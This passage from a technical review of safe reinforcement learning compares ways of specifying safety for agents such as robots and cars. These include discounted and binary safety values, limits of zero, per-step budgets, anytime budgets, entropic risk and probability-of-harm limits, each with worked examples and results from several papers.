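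Margins are harder to interpret when outcomes are random. If an action leads to a margin of 2 with probability 0.7 and $-1$ with probability 0.3, the average is 1.1, even though the risk of a collision is 30%. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues describe solving this by replacing the margin with an indicator that is 1 in the forbidden set and 0 elsewhere. The undiscounted value is then the probability of ever entering that set. They also note that the two discounted forms become identical for this indicator. Both then give the discounted risk.

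*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) also replaces an undiscounted measure of lasting safety with a discounted one that can be interpreted as a probability. Its update gives the current safety indicator a weight of $1-\gamma$, as in an update for the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time. That probability is never lower than the probability of staying safe forever, so it can overstate lasting safety.

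### One value for the task and for safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the random-end form with the task reward. Without the adversarial disturbances that they also include, their joint value is

$$J(x,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,Km\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}J(x',a')\big],\;Y(x,a)\Big\}.$$

$Y$ is the discounted safety value of the current policy, and $K$ scales the margin. If an action leads to harm, $Y$ is negative and caps the joint value, however much reward the action would bring. If the action is safe, $Y$ should be large enough to leave the task value unchanged.

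This needs a large $K$. The proof requires $K$ to be at least 1,010 when $\gamma=0.99$, the reward is at most 1 per step and the smallest safety value among safe policies is 0.1. The required $K$ grows without limit as that smallest value tends to zero. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a large $K$ can make training numerically unstable, so they tune it in practice.

A small change in $J$ can switch the policy to a different action, which makes $Y$ jump, so the combined update is not known to contract, although it does when $Y$ is held fixed. The learning rule updates $Y$ much faster than $J$ so that $Y$ can track the changing policy. Rao and colleagues prove that this rule leads to the best task performance among safe policies. The proof covers finite tables of states and actions, and it requires that learning end up close to values whose policy is already safe.

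The proof also assumes that the safety value is negative for every action that could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer guarantee safety. The action with an average margin of 1.1 and a 30% risk could violate this assumption. The guarantee therefore fits systems with bounded disturbances better than systems where a rare random event can cause harm.

In 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot, the neural network version had an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode. The Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit of zero on most tasks. Another method earned a higher average reward on five tasks, but it also had a higher cost on four of them, and on the fifth its reward was less than 0.1% higher. Rao and colleagues note that the strict safety guarantee does not carry over to neural networks.

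### Learning a safety value without a discount

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, drop the discount and accept that the equation has several solutions. They argue that a discounted estimate needs a cautious threshold, and that no simple rule says which threshold makes a policy safe for a given $\gamma$. Their safety critic, a network that judges whether an action is safe, learns a value $b(x,a)$ that is 1 if harm is unavoidable after the action and 0 otherwise. With deterministic transitions, the equation is

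$$b(x,a)=i(x)+\big(1-i(x)\big)\min_{a'}b(x',a'),$$

where $i(x)$ is 1 in the forbidden set and 0 elsewhere.

One false solution sets $b=1$ everywhere, which declares every state unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution marks a state as safe only if the agent can avoid harm forever from there. Such a solution can still be too cautious. If a building has two unconnected safe rooms, a solution can mark the first as safe and the second as unsafe. But a solution can't mark only half of a room as safe if the agent can walk in from the other half, because the states marked as safe must be unreachable from any other state.

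To avoid the all-unsafe solution, the algorithm starts with a few state-action pairs that the designer knows to be safe, and their label always stays 0. It then repeats three steps:

- The agent acts at random among the actions that the network considers safe, and records the transitions.
- The algorithm uses the equation to find transitions that the network should label as unsafe.
- It trains the network on the safe and unsafe examples, recomputes the unsafe labels, and continues until the network agrees with all of them.

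The known safe examples prevented the collapse in the experiments, but there is no proof that they always will. The network may also satisfy the equation on the recorded transitions but not in other states.

Castellano and colleagues compared the method with the random-end form at $\gamma=0.9999$ on only one small task, keeping a pendulum above the horizontal. The method caused fewer failures during training, and its final policy was safe in almost every episode. The discounted version matched this only with cautious thresholds that excluded many safe actions.

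A binary value cannot express a risk limit between 0 and 1. In the five-state example, it would exclude action 1 in states 2 and 3, just as a limit of zero does.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it computes | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-arrival value, Yun and colleagues | Average of $\beta^{\tau_E}$ over runs, with failures counted as 0 | Known deterministic dynamics, a proven base set | Positive exactly when safe arrival is possible; the final layer enforces safety |
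| Reach-avoid certificate, *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* | Discounted score between $-M$ for success and $M$ for harm | Exact values; outcomes may be random | Lower bound on the probability of success, but not after the learned correction |
| Discounted margins, El-Hajj and colleagues | Smallest discounted margin | Deterministic dynamics | One solution with the correct sign |
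| Random-end form, in the survey by Ganai and colleagues | Average worst margin up to a random end | Deterministic dynamics for the safety reading | One solution; the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1 |
| λ-Reachability, Chen and colleagues | Worst margin over stretches of random length | A fixed policy, long recordings | Contraction for $\delta<1$; the undiscounted value as $\lambda$ approaches 1 |
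| Joint value, Rao and colleagues | Task value capped by a safety value | Finite tables, a large margin scale, learning that ends near a safe policy | Best task performance among safe policies |
| Binary critic, Castellano and colleagues | Whether harm is unavoidable after an action | Deterministic dynamics, known safe examples | Every exact solution except "all unsafe" marks only safe states as safe |

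## Does a limit on expected cost amount to safety?

Safety Gymnasium tasks usually allow an average cost of 25 per episode. A robot that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode meets this limit, and so does a robot that incurs 500 in one episode out of 20 and nothing in the other 19. The two robots are equally good if each unit of cost is a little wear on a joint, but the second is far more dangerous if each unit is a step spent pressing against a person.

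Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) point out in *Safe Score Matching* that the average is also taken over starting states, so safe ones can offset dangerous ones. Tomashevskiy notes that a policy can stay within its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions during an episode.

### Limiting the probability of any violation

One response is to limit the share of runs that contain any violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) starts from such a limit but finds no straightforward way to optimise a policy under it when the transition probabilities are unknown. It instead limits the average share of unsafe steps, and warns that this is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original limit. A robot that is unsafe for 50 of the 1,000 steps in every run meets a 5% limit on the average share, although every run contains a violation. A tighter limit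 on the average share restores the original guarantee up to a chosen horizon. For 1,000 steps, a limit of 0.005% is low enough, since the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most 0.05 and so at most 5% of runs can contain a violation.

More recent work trains directly on the probability of staying safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) scores each whole run by whether it stayed in the safe set, and uses that score in the usual policy gradient in place of a sum of costs. The paper proves that if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability the policy's violation of the limit stays small throughout training. The remaining violation comes from the bias of the estimates and an error that shrinks as the number of runs per update grows.

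Their formula requires roughly 200,000 runs per update to estimate the probability to within 0.01 at each of 1,000 updates, with 90% confidence overall. Estimating the gradient takes even more runs if the policy has many parameters. Their controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone worked on the real machines without further training, but they acknowledge that these experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

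### The case for a limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive limits for costs such as battery use but reject them for catastrophic failures, because no amount of catastrophe is acceptable. They also argue that a positive limit confuses the specification of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. In their experience, the violation an agent needs to make progress is about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on an easier one, and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. So a designer who picks the limit that works best for training is choosing a number that has little to do with how much harm is tolerable.

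Most of the objections to averages do not apply when the limit is exactly zero, because such a limit rules out every cost.

Existing algorithms handle this limit badly. CPO, for example, reduces cost as fast as possible whenever its policy exceeds the limit. An agent that still makes costly mistakes in some room reduces its cost fastest by staying out of the room, so it may never learn to collect the reward there safely. Wagner and colleagues' update requires only a fixed fraction (75% in their main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available in one small step, and uses the remaining freedom in the step to raise reward. In finite models, the exact version of this update converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward at that cost.

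They compared it with ten other algorithms, all with a limit of zero. The table shows four of the eleven on two tasks. "Safe reward" is the average reward across all episodes, counting any episode with a violation as 0.

| Algorithm | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Goal: episodes without violation | Point Goal: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
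| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 96% | 8.1 | 34% | 2.2 |

SB-TRPO combines safety and reward well, but on Point Goal 32% of its episodes contain a violation. Its average cost there is 18, which is within the usual limit of 25 even though the episodes with violations average about 56. Setting the limit to zero changed the algorithm's target, but the trained policy still has the uneven costs that critics of averages worry about.

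Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the older algorithms with a limit of 15. They report that on the easier tasks this made the policies much less safe without substantially improving reward. TRPO-Lagrangian fits that description on Car Circle, where its share of safe episodes fell from 81% to 44% and its safe reward from 11 to 6.8. But CPO's safe reward on the same task rose substantially, from 0.96 to 8.3, while its share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 54%, a loss of safety that some designers would not accept.

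A zero limit is hardest to defend where some risk is unavoidable. The theorem still guarantees the lowest possible cost in that case, so a car would give up any amount of progress for the slightest reduction in risk. Even where zero cost is attainable, requiring it can sharply reduce reward, as in the five-state example, where the best expected reward falls from 3.97 to 2.18.

### A condition at every step

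Li and colleagues require a safety condition to hold at every step, from almost every starting state that allows it. They use the worst-moment value from the previous section to divide the states into two groups. In states where the agent can still stay safe forever, it maximises reward using only actions that keep it safe. In the other states, it tries to minimise the worst future violation.

The safe actions in a state may fall into separate groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy that draws its actions from a single bell curve may center the curve between the two groups and hit the obstacle. Li and colleagues therefore use a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. Such a policy can produce actions for either route.

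On two simulated running and swimming tasks with a speed limit, they compared it with methods that limit expected cost to 25 and with others that also use a condition at every step.

| Method | Kind of limit | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | Every step | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| CAL | Expected total | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
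| ALGD | Expected total | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| RAC | Every step | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |

Safe Score Matching's lower cost is to be expected, since CAL and ALGD were allowed to incur some cost. The more informative result is that it gave up little or no reward in exchange. The stricter formulation does not guarantee safety by itself, since two of RAC's five training runs on HalfCheetah broke the speed limit at almost every step. Safe Score Matching and RAC both depend on a learned estimate of which states are safe, and Li and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

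The analysis also assumes deterministic dynamics. If outcomes are random, requiring a condition to hold at every step with probability 1 is the same as requiring the probability of ever breaking it to be zero. No policy can meet that requirement when some risk of breaking the condition is unavoidable.

### Spending a budget step by step

Tomashevskiy keeps the cumulative budget but enforces it while the agent is running. If $R_t$ is what remains of the budget at step $t$ and the episode lasts $T$ steps, the next action may cost at most

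$$\tau_t=\frac{R_t}{T-t}$$

Here $\tau_t$ is a threshold, not a hitting time, and the original formula adds a tiny number to the denominator. In dense or rapidly changing traffic, the program lowers the threshold further. If the policy proposes an action above the threshold, a safety shield replaces it with a fallback action.

If the cost estimates are right and an admissible fallback always exists, this keeps every run within the budget, not just the average, because no step can use more than what is left. Tomashevskiy's theorem also assumes that the thresholds add up to no more than the budget, but this is often false and the conclusion holds without it. For example, with a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, an agent that never incurs a cost sees its threshold rise from 0.025 to 25, and the thresholds add up to about 187.

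The rule suits graded costs, such as closeness to other vehicles, better than costs of 0 or 1. With the same budget, it would forbid every action that costs 1 until about the last 25 steps and then allow one at each step. It also depends on the number of steps remaining, which is unknown when an episode ends at a hitting time. Using a safe upper bound instead makes the threshold very strict.

In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline was the same policy with no shield and no cost limit, so the result does not show that a per-step threshold works better than training with an expected limit.

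### A budget that no run may exceed

When the budget is a physical resource such as a car's fuel, a single run can exhaust it even if average use across runs is within the limit, as McMahan and Zhu (2024) observe in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They study constraints that require the cost so far to stay within the budget at every time in every run. Refuelling counts as a negative cost. If costs are never negative, checking the total at the end of each run is enough, which is one of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues list.

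Stationary policies no longer suffice when the limit must hold in every episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which going left brings reward and damage and leaves the agent where it is, while going right ends the episode. If each move to the left brings one unit of both and the damage budget is 3, the best policy goes left three times and then right. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities at every step, so the only one that never exceeds the budget always goes right and earns nothing. If the limit of 3 applies only to the average, a stationary policy can go left with probability 0.75 each time and earn 3 on average, but it exceeds 3 units of damage in 32% of episodes.

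The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. Castellano and colleagues then compute the smallest budget $k(x,a)$ with which action $a$ is safe in state $x$:

$$k(x,a)=\max_{y}\Big[\text{damage}(x,a,y)+\min_{a'}k(y,a')\Big],$$

where $y$ ranges over all possible next states and the damage is 1 if it can occur on that move and 0 otherwise. The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least $k(x,a)$. Probabilities play no part in this equation, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a certain one. If a robot has a tiny chance of a bump at every step and its episodes have no maximum length, no finite budget is enough.

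Finding the best policy under such limits is also NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show this with a single state and two actions. At each step the agent takes or leaves an item with a value and a weight, so finding the best policy means solving the knapsack problem. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard.

The extra computation depends on how many different running totals can occur. With whole-number costs and a budget of 25 there are at most 26, so the model becomes at most 26 times as large. With arbitrary decimals, 15 yes-or-no choices can produce 32,768 totals, and the exact method took about a minute on a problem of that length. Rounding the totals down made it possible to solve problems of 100 steps in about two seconds, but the true total can then exceed the budget by up to 10%. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*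 (McMahan, 2024) later gave one approximation algorithm that covers these limits as well as deterministic policies under a limit on expected cost.

For harm that ends the episode, a budget on each run has little to offer, because it forbids either all risk or none.

### Giving bad runs more weight

A designer who doesn't want to forbid bad runs outright can give them more weight. The entropic risk of a total cost $C$ is

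$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big],$$

where a larger $\beta>0$ means more aversion to risk. With $\beta=0.01$, the robot that incurs 25 in every episode has an entropic risk of 25, and the one that incurs 500 in one episode out of 20 has an entropic risk of 212.

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, prove that when such a measure applies to an undiscounted total in a transient model, some stationary policy is optimal, provided the optimal value is finite. The exponential explains why. If the agent has already incurred a cost of $C_0$ and will incur $C_1$ from now on, then

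$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta(C_0+C_1)}\big]=e^{\beta C_0}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C_1}\big].$$

The factor $e^{\beta C_0}$ is the same for every action, so the best choice doesn't depend on the past.

With a discount, the future cost at step $t$ enters the exponent as $\gamma^tC_1$, so the agent acts as if its risk aversion were $\beta\gamma^t$. *RASR* (2022) derives this result for discounted rewards. The agent is therefore less cautious in a given state if it reaches that state later, and the best policy may have to change with time.

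Discounting is also not equivalent to a random exit under risk aversion. Su and colleagues compare two processes with a reward of $-0.2$ at every step. One has a discount of 0.9, and the other is undiscounted but continues with probability 0.9 after each step. Both have an expected total of $-2$. The discounted total is $-2$ in every run, while the undiscounted total varies with the length of the run, so only the second process's value falls as risk aversion grows.

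Without a discount, the entropic risk can be infinite even when the process is transient. If every step costs 1 and the episode continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the expected cost is 10, but the entropic risk is infinite for every $\beta$ above about 0.105. Each additional step multiplies an episode's probability by 0.9 and its weight by $e^\beta$.

Since $\beta$ is hard to interpret, Su and colleagues also study entropic value at risk (EVaR), which searches over $\beta$ to approximate the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs, where $\alpha$ is chosen in advance. For $\alpha=0.05$, EVaR is 25 for the first robot and 500 for the second. Stationary policies remain optimal for EVaR, but not in general for the plain average over the worst 5% of runs, because whether a run belongs to the worst 5% depends on the cost it has already incurred.

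These results concern a single total. In a safety problem with a separate reward, the designer might maximise expected reward under a limit on the entropic risk of the cost. The factor $e^{\beta C_0}$ then multiplies the cost but not the reward. It therefore no longer cancels, and the agent may again have to remember the cost it has already incurred.

### When the average is a probability

Under p-safety, where the cost is the one-step risk and harm ends the episode, the expected total is the probability of harm. An average of 0.05 cannot conceal a run with 500 harms, because no run contains more than one. Nor would a risk measure add anything. If the cost is 1 on entry to the forbidden set, the entropic risk is

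$$\frac1\beta\log\big(1+S\,(e^\beta-1)\big),$$

which rises and falls with the safety function $S$. A limit on one is a limit on the other. With $\beta=1$, for example, an entropic limit of 0.62 is the same as $p=0.5$.

The objection that a positive limit confuses specification with tuning is also much weaker here. A limit of $p=0.01$ means one harmful episode in a hundred, and people can debate whether that is acceptable before anyone trains an agent, whereas a benchmark limit of 25 has no meaning outside the benchmark.

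Two of the objections still hold. First, if starting states vary, the average cost can meet the limit even though some of those states are dangerous, unless the limit applies to each starting state, as in strong p-safety. Second, a policy can meet the limit and still take isolated dangerous actions. In the five-state example, the best policy under the limit of 0.5 takes an action with a risk of 0.8 in 62.5% of its episodes. But a cap on the risk of each action could not replace the limit on the sum, because small risks add up over a long episode.

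### Choosing p for more than one episode

We can calculate how much reward the agent loses under a given $p$, but this does not determine which $p$ is right. That depends on how bad the harm is, who bears it and how often the agent will run. The table gives the probability of at least one harm if the episodes are independent and each reaches its limit, as often happens when an agent maximises reward.

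| Limit per episode | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | Above 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the probability of any harm in 10,000 episodes at 1%, $p$ has to be about one in a million. Confirming this with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about three million episodes without harm. A designer can instead treat the machine's whole working life as one episode and set $p$ for that, but learning from such long episodes is slow.

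Real episodes may not be independent. Suppose 100 robots share a map, and on one day in a hundred an error in it makes all of them collide. Each robot has a collision risk of 0.01 per day. The probability of at least one collision on a given day is 1%, compared with 63% if the robots were independent, but a day with any collisions has 100 of them. The expected number is one per day in both cases. p-safety avoids the objection to averages for a single episode, but the objection still applies to the fleet.

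### Harm outside the forbidden set

The safety function counts only the harm the designer has placed in $U$. Suppose state 3 in the five-state example is harmful, perhaps because the robot blocks a fire exit there, and nobody noticed. The best policy under the limit of 0.5 visits state 3 in 62.5% of episodes, so its true probability of harm is 0.625. It goes there so often because state 3 has the largest reward, and a designer who overlooks a harm sets no penalty to keep the agent away from it.

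A goal set that is too large has a similar effect. If the episode ends when the robot reaches the delivery point, the cost does not include harm the robot causes afterwards, such as dropping the parcel on someone's foot. But a forbidden set that is too large may leave no admissible policy. Stricter limits do not correct an omission, because a zero limit, a condition at every step and a budget for every run all depend on the same definition of harm.
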